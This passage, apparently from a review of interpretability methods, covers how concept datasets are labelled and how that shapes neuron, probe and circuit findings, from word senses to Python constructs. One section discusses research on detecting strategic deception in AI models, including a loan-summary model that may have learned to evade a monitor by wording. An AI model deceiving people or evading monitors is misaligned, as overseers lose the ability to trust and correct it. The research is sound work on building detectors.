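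No panel of experts reviewed the changes, so these percentages are not error rates. The evidence that the changes are mostly improvements comes from retraining. The researchers replaced the SemCor labels in the training data of three disambiguation systems from 2020 and 2021 with GPT-5.5's labels and changed nothing else. They tested the systems on benchmarks that people had labelled before these language models existed. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the labels were replaced.

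| System | Tested on the original benchmark labels | Tested on the 2022 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

The systems improved against human labels, which suggests that they had not only learned GPT-5.5's quirks. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points for words in their less common senses, but fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for words in the sense that WordNet lists first, usually the most common one. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often.

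This makes OneSeC's results a little less reassuring, because training on OneSeC was almost as good as training on SemCor, and SemCor now looks like an easier standard to match. Repairing the homograph datasets from the 2020 study also looks affordable. At the same price per label, relabelling all 297 would cost roughly $1,700 with GPT-5.5 or $300 with Gemma, if they are of average size.

Labels that improve a trained system may still be unsuitable for finding neurons, because a consistent error in a few per cent of them can determine which neuron ranks first.

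### Examples written by the model that labels them

Correcting labels leaves the sentences as they were. If topic and meaning always go together in the collection, perfect labels won't separate them. A language model can write new sentences for this purpose, and Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried this for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wanted positives and negatives that differed only in whether the concept was present. Their method has five steps:

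1. Define the concept by the features that an example must have.
2. Take a template of one to three sentences from a book in Project Gutenberg, a free online library.
3. Have GPT-4o write one example that follows the template's structure and contains the concept, and another that follows it and does not.
4. Have GPT-4o label both examples again, using a separate prompt.
5. Keep the pair only if the two labels are opposite.

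The third step also changes the setting after every five examples, for instance to sport, politics or science. In one template, a woman says decisively that she wants the girls to understand something. GPT-4o used this template to write a positive example of ambition, in which Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the negative example, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something.

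Students labelled at least 360 examples for each concept by hand, and the researchers revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o matched more than 90% of the students' labels. Unless they kept some examples back for a final check, the revisions will have inflated this figure. The researchers acknowledge that some of the examples were quite subjective. The finished datasets contain between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

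Abdelwahab and colleagues used these datasets to train linear probes on seven language models. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the probe for ambition reached 91% accuracy in layer 15 and 92% in layer 32, using only the activations at the last token. A probe on the last token's input vector, before the model had processed any context, did little better than guessing. The final punctuation mark therefore wasn't a useful cue in these datasets, although it was in the dataset of ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues examined.

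Vocabulary was a much better predictor. A probe reached 87% when the researchers gave it the average of the input vectors of all the tokens in an example, which records roughly which words are present but not how they fit together. The templates control sentence structure but not vocabulary. Among the published examples for ambition, the positives mention a milestone, innovative apps and a refusal to settle for mediocrity, while two of the negatives are about looking through albums.

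The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the original probes rely on a meaningful connection between activations and labels. But shuffling breaks the labels' connection with a vocabulary cue as thoroughly as their connection with the concept, so accuracy would fall whichever one the original probes relied on.

In a further experiment with longer texts, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. On average, the output of the last-token probe rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A probe that used a running average over the story so far did not detect the changes. Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model does more than register words. They may be right, but an average over hundreds of words would dilute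 any signal, including a vocabulary cue in the latest sentence. Averaging over the current sentence alone would be a fairer comparison.

They acknowledge that one model generated all the training and test examples from the same prompt, so the test accuracy may be misleading. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the stories too, so the probes could have learned how GPT-4o tends to write about ambition. Testing them on job applications or interviews with athletes, with labels from people, would provide some evidence for the transfer claim.

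### Labelling a trillion tokens

Four concepts are few enough for students to check, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling system, Atlas, that covers more than 33,000. Atlas first attaches hundreds of millions of free-form tags to millions of documents, then merges the tags into a standard list of concepts. Finally, it trains an annotator, a model that can assign these concepts to any new text, one chunk at a time. Atlas has labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

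Each stage could introduce its own errors. If the second stage merged the tag "bank" from articles about finance with the same tag from articles about rivers, the resulting concept would represent the word rather than either meaning. If it kept near-synonyms apart, the list would draw distinctions that are too fine, as WordNet's finest senses do. The annotator could then learn a misleading cue from the labelled chunks and apply it to the whole corpus.

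Madsen and colleagues include a study of whether people can interpret the concepts. The annotator could still assign an interpretable concept to the wrong text, and such errors are hard to measure at this scale. Checking just 100 labels per concept would take 3.3 million judgements.

Overall accuracy does not show whether labels for a rare concept are reliable, because errors on that concept barely change it. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of a million chunks, and the annotator finds 90 of them but also assigns the concept to 0.1% of the others. It labels 99.9% of all chunks correctly, but only about 8% of its positive labels are correct.

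Madsen and colleagues also use Atlas's labels for an unusual purpose, which is to train a model, Steerling-8B. The model has a component that represents the labelled concepts, and it produces its output partly through that component. Suau and colleagues instead searched finished models for neurons that matched their labels. Training with labelled concepts means the researcher no longer has to find the concept, but the model also learns the concept partly from any faulty labels.

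Larger models reportedly predict the concepts more accurately. This may be because they represent the meaning of the text more accurately. But if predictions are scored against the annotator's labels, a model can also improve its score by learning the annotator's mistakes. Only labels from another source could distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement between models that make the same mistakes

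Researchers often check a model's labels by asking a second model, which works well if the two make different mistakes. But if both models label the same 1,000 sentences yes or no and are wrong on the same 100, they agree on every sentence and the check finds none of the errors.

| Errors that both models make | Sentences on which they agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
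| 10, as expected if errors are independent | 820 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The models agree most when they share all their errors, which is also when their agreement is least useful as a check.

Leading language models seem to share errors about word senses. On the 307 hard items, the average kappa was 0.600 between lexicographers, 0.788 between models, and 0.549 between a model and a lexicographer. Philippov and colleagues treat the high agreement between models as a sign of common biases, not as evidence that the models are right. In their example of a "negotiation text" at a climate conference, three leading models chose the sense of "negotiation" that means a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the sense that means the activity of negotiating.

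The same problem arises when the second model is the one under study. If a labelling model relies on money words to recognise a financial "bank", its labels will favour a neuron that responds to money words, as a faulty labelling rule would, and another labelling model that relies on the same words will confirm those labels. In the datasets for ambition, vocabulary alone gives 87% accuracy, so a probe can match most of GPT-4o's labels by detecting only typical words.

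Human annotators can share habits too, as SemCor's surplus of first senses suggests, but their labels are useful because they can be wrong in different places from a model's. The retraining results for SemCor are convincing because the labels come from one source and the test from another. Comparing GPT-5.5's labels with Gemma's would have given much weaker evidence, even though the two models dispute almost the same proportion of the corpus.

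A check therefore has to include labels that the models don't dispute. The lexicographers reviewed none of the 4,554 lexEN items on which GPT-5.5 mostly accepted the old label. Five other model families all dispute the old label on only 16 of these items, and at least four of the five dispute it on 51. These counts miss any errors that the models share with the original annotators.

Philippov and colleagues recognise that estimating those errors would require experts to review a random sample. The sample need not be large. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. That is fewer items than the 363 the lexicographers have already reviewed.

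### Labels that depend on what a model believes

For some concepts that matter to AI safety, a text doesn't contain the evidence needed to label it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this argument about strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, but a transcript records only what the model wrote. To test a detector that monitors a model's activations for signs of deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have them.

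Misleading behaviour need not involve any strategy. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe.

Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries look the same in both cases.

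Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In MASK, an honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. When the President asks, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that the documents are secure. MASK would label this answer as dishonest. But the answer also describes the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins, so the model may be writing fiction, and writing a character's lie isn't the same as lying.

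When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models how plausible such prompts were, three of them rated most of MASK's sections as far less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have lowered the ratings, so they are limited evidence of how the models interpreted the prompts while answering them. Even so, a neuron that separates these answers from honest ones might encode fiction.

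A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Anyone who assumes that Gemini always knows what it is would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, although it may be closer to an honest mistake.

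These problems are less severe with animals. Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a conversation, its words are its only actions, so researchers have nothing else to compare them with. Using a language model to label the transcripts doesn't solve this, because the labelling model has no more evidence than a human reader.

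The best reply is that some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when such a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the deception label is seldom in doubt. Smith and colleagues accept that such labels are sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without written reasoning. Researchers can therefore build a usable dataset now without a general theory of what models believe.

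That dataset's weakness would be its negatives, which would include any deception that a model didn't write down. Every positive would contain text about deceiving someone, so a detector for words about deception could get a perfect score, just as a detector for the word "oil" does on a sense concept. The dataset can support a claim about detecting stated intentions, but not the transfer claim for deception that leaves no written trace. Smith and colleagues expect such deception to become more likely as models improve.

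Another reply is to look for lies instead of deception. Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to produce than strategic deception because the model doesn't need a plan or a victim. But the label still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a character's false statement in a story should count as a lie.

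Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. They treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps predict what the system will do. On this view, a label is partly a prediction of how the model would behave in other circumstances, which researchers can test. They can give the model different information about its listener and check whether its story changes. They can also study agents that write code or use other tools, whose actions may contradict their reports. Each label would then require a series of experiments and cost far more than the fraction of a cent that GPT-5.5 costs per word sense.

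## Python constructs read from a declared population of prompts

A parser, a program that splits source code into its grammatical parts, can determine whether the word `for` in a Python program starts a loop. Labelling these loops doesn't require guessing what a model believes, as with deception, or choosing between dictionary senses that experts can't agree on. But wrong labels are not the only problem with concept datasets. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used labels of this kind and found that which neurons appeared to respond to a for loop still depended heavily on which correctly labelled prompts the model saw.

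A construct here is one named piece of Python, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`. Wilam listed 206 of them, covering every entry in the grammar that appears as text and every built-in name, and generated prompts for 188. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code with 147,456 neurons in its MLP layers.

### Three sets of prompts for the `for` loop

| Set | What the prompts contain | Example |
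|---|---|---|
| A | `for` starting a loop | `for iterator in range(3):` and a body |
| B | `for` in any other use | in a comment, a string or a variable name, or in `[(d, 2) for k, d in zip(...)]` |
| C | ordinary code, chosen without regard to any construct | any short program |

The last example in set B is a comprehension, which builds a list in a single expression. It uses the same word, but it is a different construct in Python's grammar.

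Wilam records each neuron's activation at the word `for`, without pooling across the prompt, then subtracts the neuron's average over set B from its average over set A. A neuron that responds to `for` in any use has similar averages in both sets, so the subtraction removes most of its response. The sense concepts in the 2020 search for expert units had no such control.

However, set B introduces a cue of its own, because the word is always working code in set A but is usually part of a comment, a string or a name in set B. Only 18 of the 188 constructs share their word or symbol with another construct, and even for those, the other grammatical use makes up only about a fifth of set B (calculated from the published totals). A neuron that distinguishes working code from comments could therefore score highly for `for`, `while` and `len`. The neurons that score highest for `for` tend to score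 highly for many other constructs, as expected if some of them respond to this cue, but they could also be responding to something more specific to Python's grammar.

### Surroundings drawn at recorded rates

Two prompts with a for loop can differ in their variable names, length, nesting and neighbouring statements, and a neuron may respond to any of these. A researcher who writes a few prompts by hand chooses all of these herself, but if she collects real programs, they vary in ways she can't easily describe.

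Wilam instead lists the factors, measures how often their values occur in 253,398 public Python files, and has a program draw values at those rates. The list defines a population, meaning all the prompts the program could produce, and any result is about that population. The program logs every draw, so another researcher can reweight the prompts to see how the results would change with a different mixture.

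For each construct, the program starts from eight basic shapes. The `for` loop has 1,280 possible shapes, one of which loops over a range and counts. Each of the eight basic shapes appears in 90 settings, which combine five subject vocabularies, three locations (top level, function or method), three amounts of surrounding code and two draws of the names, giving 720 prompts for set A.

The settings form a balanced grid rather than following corpus rates, so exactly a third of the loops are at the top level, whatever the proportion in real programs. Even when individual factors occur at realistic rates, their combinations may be unrealistic. For example, one generated loop, supposedly from e-commerce code, runs over `ParseNolintSuppressions_store.ParseNolintSuppressions`. Wilam lists the difference between generated prompts and real code as not yet measured, so the results can't support a claim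 that they transfer to the programs people write.

### A neuron's response in its own units

Neurons differ greatly in how much their activations vary. A difference of 0.8 between sets A and B would be large for a neuron that usually varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Wilam uses set C to find each neuron's ordinary average, μ₀, and ordinary spread, σ₀, and converts every activation x to

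z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀.

The neuron's score for the construct is its average z over set A minus its average z over set B. For example, suppose a neuron's average activation is 2.0 on set A, which contains loops, and 1.2 on set B. If its spread is 0.5, its score is (2.0 − 1.2)/0.5 = 1.6. A neuron with the same averages and a spread of 10 would score 0.08.

What counts as ordinary depends on where in the prompt the activation comes from. A neuron may behave differently at a keyword and at a variable name, or in the first line and the twentieth. The method therefore keeps a separate average and spread for 20 kinds of position, from four classes of token and five sections of the prompt. This choice affects the results. With coarser divisions, the highest-scoring neurons changed by more than they did when Wilam redrew the prompts, for between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs in the main analysis. (The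 other 19 are missing because the model's tokenizer splits or merges their text in inconsistent ways.)

The full list of 147,456 scores is the construct's *calibrated concept profile*. Wilam calls the top 5% of neurons (7,373) the construct's carriers. Carriers are a much looser category than expert units, and there are too many to inspect by hand.

### Why the program draws everything twice

To find out how much a profile depends on luck, Wilam generated the prompts twice, with the same eight shapes but new surroundings. The two profiles had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, which corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees. The distance between them,

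d = √(2(1 − cosine)),

is the redraw noise, and Wilam expresses every other change in a profile as a multiple of it.

The two profiles had a similarity of 0.986 in the trained model and about 0.71 in an untrained copy with random weights, so some of the agreement must come from the prompts and the architecture rather than from training. The contrast is clearer for the carriers. The two draws share 84% of them in the trained model and 28% in the untrained one, compared with 5% expected by chance. Both draws use the same eight shapes, so the redraw noise does not include the effect of choosing different loops.

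For 31 constructs, Wilam also shuffled the labels for sets A and B and recalculated the profiles. The real profiles were at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, with a median of 10.7 times, so the arithmetic alone evidently doesn't produce them. But as in the probing experiments on ambition, shuffling can't show whether the response is to the construct or to an accompanying cue.

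### The same labels with a different mixture

The most important result for concept datasets is that the profiles changed when the proportions of the surrounding factors changed, even though the construct and the labels stayed the same. The profiles moved by a median of 2.34 times the redraw noise, and the median cosine similarity fell to 0.91, an angle of about 25 degrees. Only four of the 188 constructs moved by less than the redraw noise.

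Whether a neuron counts as a carrier can depend on the mix of prompts, even when the parser labels every prompt correctly. Suppose a neuron scores 3.0 for loops inside functions and 0.5 for loops at the top level, and needs an average of at least 2.0 to count as a carrier. If half the loops are inside functions, its average is 1.75 and it does not qualify. If 90% are inside functions, its average is 2.75 and it qualifies, although it responds to each kind of loop in the same way as before.

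The released data include a second version of set A for this check, with only 60 prompts per construct, so sampling noise may contribute to the shift. The effect is probably small, because a median of 56 prompts was enough to reach a similarity of 0.99 with the full profile.

| What changes | Shift in the profile (redraw noise = 1) |
|---|---|
| Proportions of surrounding factors | 2.34 (median) |
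| Neighbouring constructs in set B, for `for` | 2.95 |
| Neighbouring constructs in set B, for `with` | 5.50 |
| 1,000 training steps, near the start | 8.56 (median) |
| 1,000 training steps, after 84 billion tokens | 3.56 (median) |

The second and third rows concern a control that failed. Sets A and B were supposed to contain similar proportions of each companion, meaning another construct near the target. The design allowed a difference of at most 15 percentage points for any companion. For each of the eight compound statements, which include `for`, `while`, `if` and `with`, the largest difference was between 19 and 68 points. For example, every set B prompt for `while` contains a comparison such as `x > 0`, but only 69% of the set A prompts do. Neurons that respond to comparisons would therefore get lower scores for `while` than they should.

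Wilam could correct for this mismatch in only two constructs, `for` and `with`, by giving some set B prompts more weight. The carriers of `for` stayed the same to within the redraw noise, but only 77% of the carriers of `with` did. The correction relies on a fraction of the prompts and makes the profiles noisier, so Wilam keeps the original profiles and reports the mismatch as a restriction. Length is another restriction. Adding code before the construct affected 49% of the neurons for `for` and 55% for `with`, although part of this effect comes from how the method divides prompts into sections.

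The right mixture of prompts depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how the model handles loops in short scripts needs a different population from one who studies large applications. The text collections in the BERT experiments differed in many ways, but with generated prompts and a log of every draw, Wilam could show that a profile shifts when only the surroundings change.

### What loops and comprehensions share

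A neuron might follow the word `for` in any role, or it might follow the role of a loop whatever the word. Wilam compared the carriers in two cases:

- The same word in two roles. Loops and comprehensions share 25% to 27% of their carriers.
- The same role with two tokens. The model's tokenizer treats an indented `for` and a `for` at the start of a line as different tokens, with unrelated input vectors. Loops that begin with these two tokens share 49%.

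Chance would give an overlap of 5%, and two draws of the prompts for the same construct share about 85%. Wilam concludes that the model represents `for` neither purely as a word nor purely as a role.

However, the comparison is slightly biased against finding neurons for the word `for`. Subtracting set B removes most of the response of any neuron that is active on every `for`, so such a neuron can't easily be a carrier for either loops or comprehensions. The overlap would therefore be low even if the model had thousands of neurons for the word. The 49% is interesting because both groups of prompts are correctly labelled examples of the same construct, yet a dataset that contained only indented loops would yield a substantially different set of neurons.

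### Probes that can't rank the constructs

Wilam also trained linear probes on one layer's output to distinguish set A from set B for 164 constructs. The test prompts had shapes that the probes hadn't seen in training. The median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained model and 0.999 at the end of the model's training, and the lowest result at any trained checkpoint was 0.902. Distinguishing loops from comprehensions was just as easy.

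When nearly every construct scores close to 1, accuracy can't show which constructs the model represents more strongly or how a representation changes during training. Better labels don't help, since the probes already make almost no errors. High accuracy also doesn't show what the probes rely on, because a probe that distinguished working code from comments would do well on most of these tasks.

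### Removing the carriers

For 16 constructs, the grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Wilam set each construct's carriers to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted these tokens, then did the same with random sets of equal size. In the fully trained model, removing the carriers raised the loss by more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs. The median difference was 0.40 nats, which lowers the required token's probability by about a third. The difference for `try` was by far the largest, at 5.95 nats, which lowers the probability by a factor of nearly 400.

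This is good evidence that the model uses large groups of neurons, but weaker evidence for individual constructs. For only eight of the 16 constructs did removing the carriers hurt predictions more than removing any of the 320 random sets. Random sets are also a fairly easy comparison, because the carriers of one construct often carry many others, so removing them could damage the model's handling of Python in general. A better control would be to remove the carriers of `with` and check whether predictions about `for` worsen as much as predictions about `with`.

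The carriers also change during training. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, applied the method to 35 checkpoints from two trillion tokens of training. The loss at these positions stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing at the end. Only 14% of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the last checkpoint, where removing the earlier set had an effect indistinguishable from removing random neurons. Neurons that left a construct's set returned 57% of the time, against 17% for comparable neurons, so the current carriers seem to come from a larger pool. A list of neurons for `for` is therefore specific to one checkpoint as well as to one population of prompts.

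Both papers are preprints by Wilam alone, and they study one small model using prompts with a median length of 55 tokens. Python was also a favourable choice, because a parser can label its constructs with more certainty than it could label the senses of "bank" or the presence of ambition. The dependence on the mixture matters more because other researchers have found something similar when they trace circuits.

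### Circuits found from different prompts

A circuit is a set of connected components that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task when researchers disable the rest. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole MLP layers. Researchers choose them by measuring how much each component or connection affects the model's answers to a batch of prompts, so the batch has much the same role as a concept dataset.

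Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled such batches of prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits. They used three language models and three standard tasks, including subject-verb agreement. Two circuits for the same task and model had an average overlap (intersection over union, IoU) of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

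Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that rewording is more harmful than resampling, the opposite of what these figures suggest. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A better way of scoring connections made circuits more stable under resampling but didn't remove the dependence on templates. Models trained to have mostly zero weights still used different circuits for different templates. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

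Averaging may explain some of the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues calculated each circuit by averaging over a whole batch, which can combine several mechanisms without any sign of it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks didn't share a mechanism.

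They then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Of 136 pairs, only 43 had circuits that worked on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs, one circuit worked for both variants but the other didn't, and in seven neither did. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, likewise found that circuits for a single task cluster by prompt structure.

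Individual neurons recur across prompts far less than larger model components do. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts in six tasks and checked which parts recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. The recurring parts made up a median of 78% to 89% of each circuit for attention heads and whole MLP layers, depending on the method, but only about 4% for single neurons. Wilam's profiles are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they too may contain many neurons that matter for only some of those prompts.

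Li and Subramani also removed one task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks, a control that would help with the Python results. For circuits made of heads or whole layers, removing another task's circuit often damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing neurons did far more damage to the task they came from than to the others. This makes it more plausible that the Python carriers are specific to their constructs, but it doesn't replace the test on OpenCoder.

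### Different parts with the same function

A search can find different neurons without finding a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while two circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because most of the difference came from running the search again.

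Makou and colleagues also added the connections found in only one band's circuit to a core shared by all the circuits. In the largest model, these connections improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own band. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits, though unstable, vary less than random circuits of the same size.

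A Python profile could therefore move by 2.34 times the redraw noise and still describe the same computation. A researcher could test this by identifying the carriers with one mixture of prompts and removing them while the model processes prompts from another. If this hurt predictions as much as removing the second mixture's own carriers, the choice of mixture would make little difference to a use claim. It would still affect which neurons the researcher names and any claim about what a particular neuron encodes.

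Another approach is to report only the components that remain when the dataset changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) repeats the search for a circuit on random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if a limited number of changes to the dataset provably wouldn't alter that decision. For pictures of African crocodiles, the method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds. Its circuits were up to 80% smaller and up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, and they performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the dataset, so it wouldn't expose a cue that accompanies nearly every example, such as a bird in almost every crocodile picture.

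## Designing a concept dataset for a claim about generalisation

If almost every picture of a crocodile also contains a bird, a researcher needs pictures of crocodiles without birds and birds without crocodiles to tell which one a neuron responds to. The financial sense of "bank" poses a similar problem, because most sentences about banks contain the word "bank" and mention money. A dataset that supports more than a separation claim has to include the exceptions, and because these are rare, the researcher has to plan how to collect them.

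### Deciding what counts as a bank

The researcher starts by writing a definition of the concept. For example, a sentence is positive if it refers, in any words, to an institution that takes deposits from the public and makes loans, or to a branch of one. She then looks for sentences that the definition leaves in doubt and decides how to label them before anyone starts labelling the dataset.

| Borderline sentence | Label | Reason |
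|---|---|---|
| The bank on the corner has a blue door. | positive | a branch counts |
| He has an account with a credit union. | positive | it takes deposits and makes loans |
| The central bank held interest rates. | negative | it takes no deposits from the public |
| She gave a pint at the blood bank. | negative | not a financial institution |
| The office closes on bank holidays. | negative | the phrase names a day |

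Some of these rulings are arbitrary, and another researcher could reasonably include central banks. Without a ruling, though, one annotator would include them and another wouldn't, so the neuron's score would depend on who labelled which sentence. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, distinguish such inconsistencies, where more than one label is defensible and similar cases have different ones, from errors, where a different label is the only right one. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with labelled names, "Wimbledon" is labelled a place in the text of one article but "miscellaneous" in its headline.

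The definition also determines what the claim is about. A neuron that responds to the financial "bank" but not to "lender" does not meet this definition, although it may still encode one sense of "bank". The researcher could make that narrower claim instead.

### Eight kinds of sentence

A sentence may or may not refer to a bank, contain the word "bank", or otherwise mention money, which gives eight possible combinations.

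| | Word and money | Word only | Money only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The bank raised its mortgage rates. | My cousin works at a bank. | The lender cut its savings rates. | We sheltered in the doorway of Barclays. |
| Negative | He dropped some coins on the river bank. | Willows grew along the bank. | The tax office refunded the fee. | The train left Leeds at six. |

We can see what each kind contributes by working out how well neurons that respond only to cues would score. A convenient measure is AUC, the probability that a random positive has a higher activation than a random negative, counting ties as half. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, as the cut-off falls. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUC's weakness on rare concepts doesn't matter here, because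 half of the finished dataset is positive.

For a neuron that is simply on or off, AUC is ½ × (1 + share of positives that activate it − share of negatives that activate it). The table shows the dataset built up one step at a time, with the positives split equally among their kinds and the negatives split equally among theirs.

| Sentences included | Neuron for the word | Neuron for money | Neuron for word and money together | Neuron for banks |
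|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives with word and money, negatives with neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add negatives with the word only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add negatives with money only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add negatives with both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Add the other three kinds of positive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the dataset has all eight kinds of sentence in equal numbers, a neuron that depends only on the word and on money can't beat chance, because every combination of the two cues is as common among the positives as among the negatives. To achieve this, the dataset needs the sentences about lenders and Barclays as well as difficult negatives.

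Other cues can still predict the label. If many of the positives without the word name a company, the negatives need company names too. The researcher can test whether sentence length, proper names or punctuation predict the label. She should also report how often the neuron is active on each of the eight kinds, since a neuron that misses only the Barclays kind still has an AUC of 0.88. She should record the mixture too, as Wilam did for Python prompts, because a different mixture could give a different score.

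### Two annotators and a third for disputes

Two people label each sentence without seeing each other's answers or the neuron's activation, and a third settles any disagreement. If each person is wrong on 5% of sentences, independently of the others, the final label is wrong only when at least two of them would be:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

For a homograph with equal sides, that raises the expected average precision of a perfect detector from about 0.94 to 0.99. The gain disappears if the annotators make the same mistakes, for instance because the definition misled them all.

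Agreement between the two annotators shows whether the definition is clear enough to apply. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose that 700 of 800 sentences are clear and 100 are borderline. If the annotators agree on 99% of the clear sentences and 70% of the borderline ones, they disagree on 37 sentences, or 4.6%. With half of the sentences positive, chance disagreement is 50%, so alpha is about 0.91. For the borderline sentences alone, alpha is 0.40. The researcher should report both figures, because the first alone would not show readers that the definition fails on the sentences it was written to settle.

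Many datasets come with much less information than this. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers with human annotation, they found these practices:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measured agreement | 52% |
| Added a separate validation step | 41% |
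| Ran a pilot study | 22% |
| Trained the annotators | 18% |
| Estimated the final error rate | 18% |

They rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers. Around half of those that measured agreement gave the number without interpreting it. Of 293 papers with automatically produced labels, only 16 reported that people had checked any of them. Ten of those 16 gave an error rate, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6% and averaged 8.9%. The OneSeC paper, like most of these, reports no human check of its labels.

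One researcher judged all 591 papers, so there is no agreement figure for these ratings either. The survey could count only the practices that papers mention, and some teams may have done more than they reported. But it covered only papers published in leading conferences and journals, and the datasets in those papers are probably better than average.

Software can help find labelling errors that annotators missed. A simple method is to train a classifier on part of the dataset and flag sentences in the rest where its prediction differs from the label. Klie and colleagues compared 18 methods for detecting such errors and found that they did much better on artificial errors than on real ones. They applied 16 of the methods to CoNLL-2003, which had 293 known errors. Fewer than four methods found each of the 165 hardest errors, and about three-quarters of those 165 were inconsistencies. If a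 large share of the blood banks have positive labels, a classifier will learn to predict that label and won't flag them, so these methods can't replace a definition of the concept.

### The best of 414,720 neurons

The researcher can now score every neuron in GPT-2 Large and keep the best. Even if no neuron has anything to do with banks, the best one will look promising. With m positives and n negatives, the AUC of an unrelated neuron averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

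√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the AUC of a neuron unrelated to the concept has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The highest of 414,720 independent values is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above the average, so the best neuron would have an AUC of about 0.5 + 4.7 × 0.041 = 0.69 by chance.

| Sentences on each side | Best AUC expected by luck |
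|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |

The neurons in a real network aren't independent. Many respond alike, which reduces the number of separate chances and lowers these figures somewhat.

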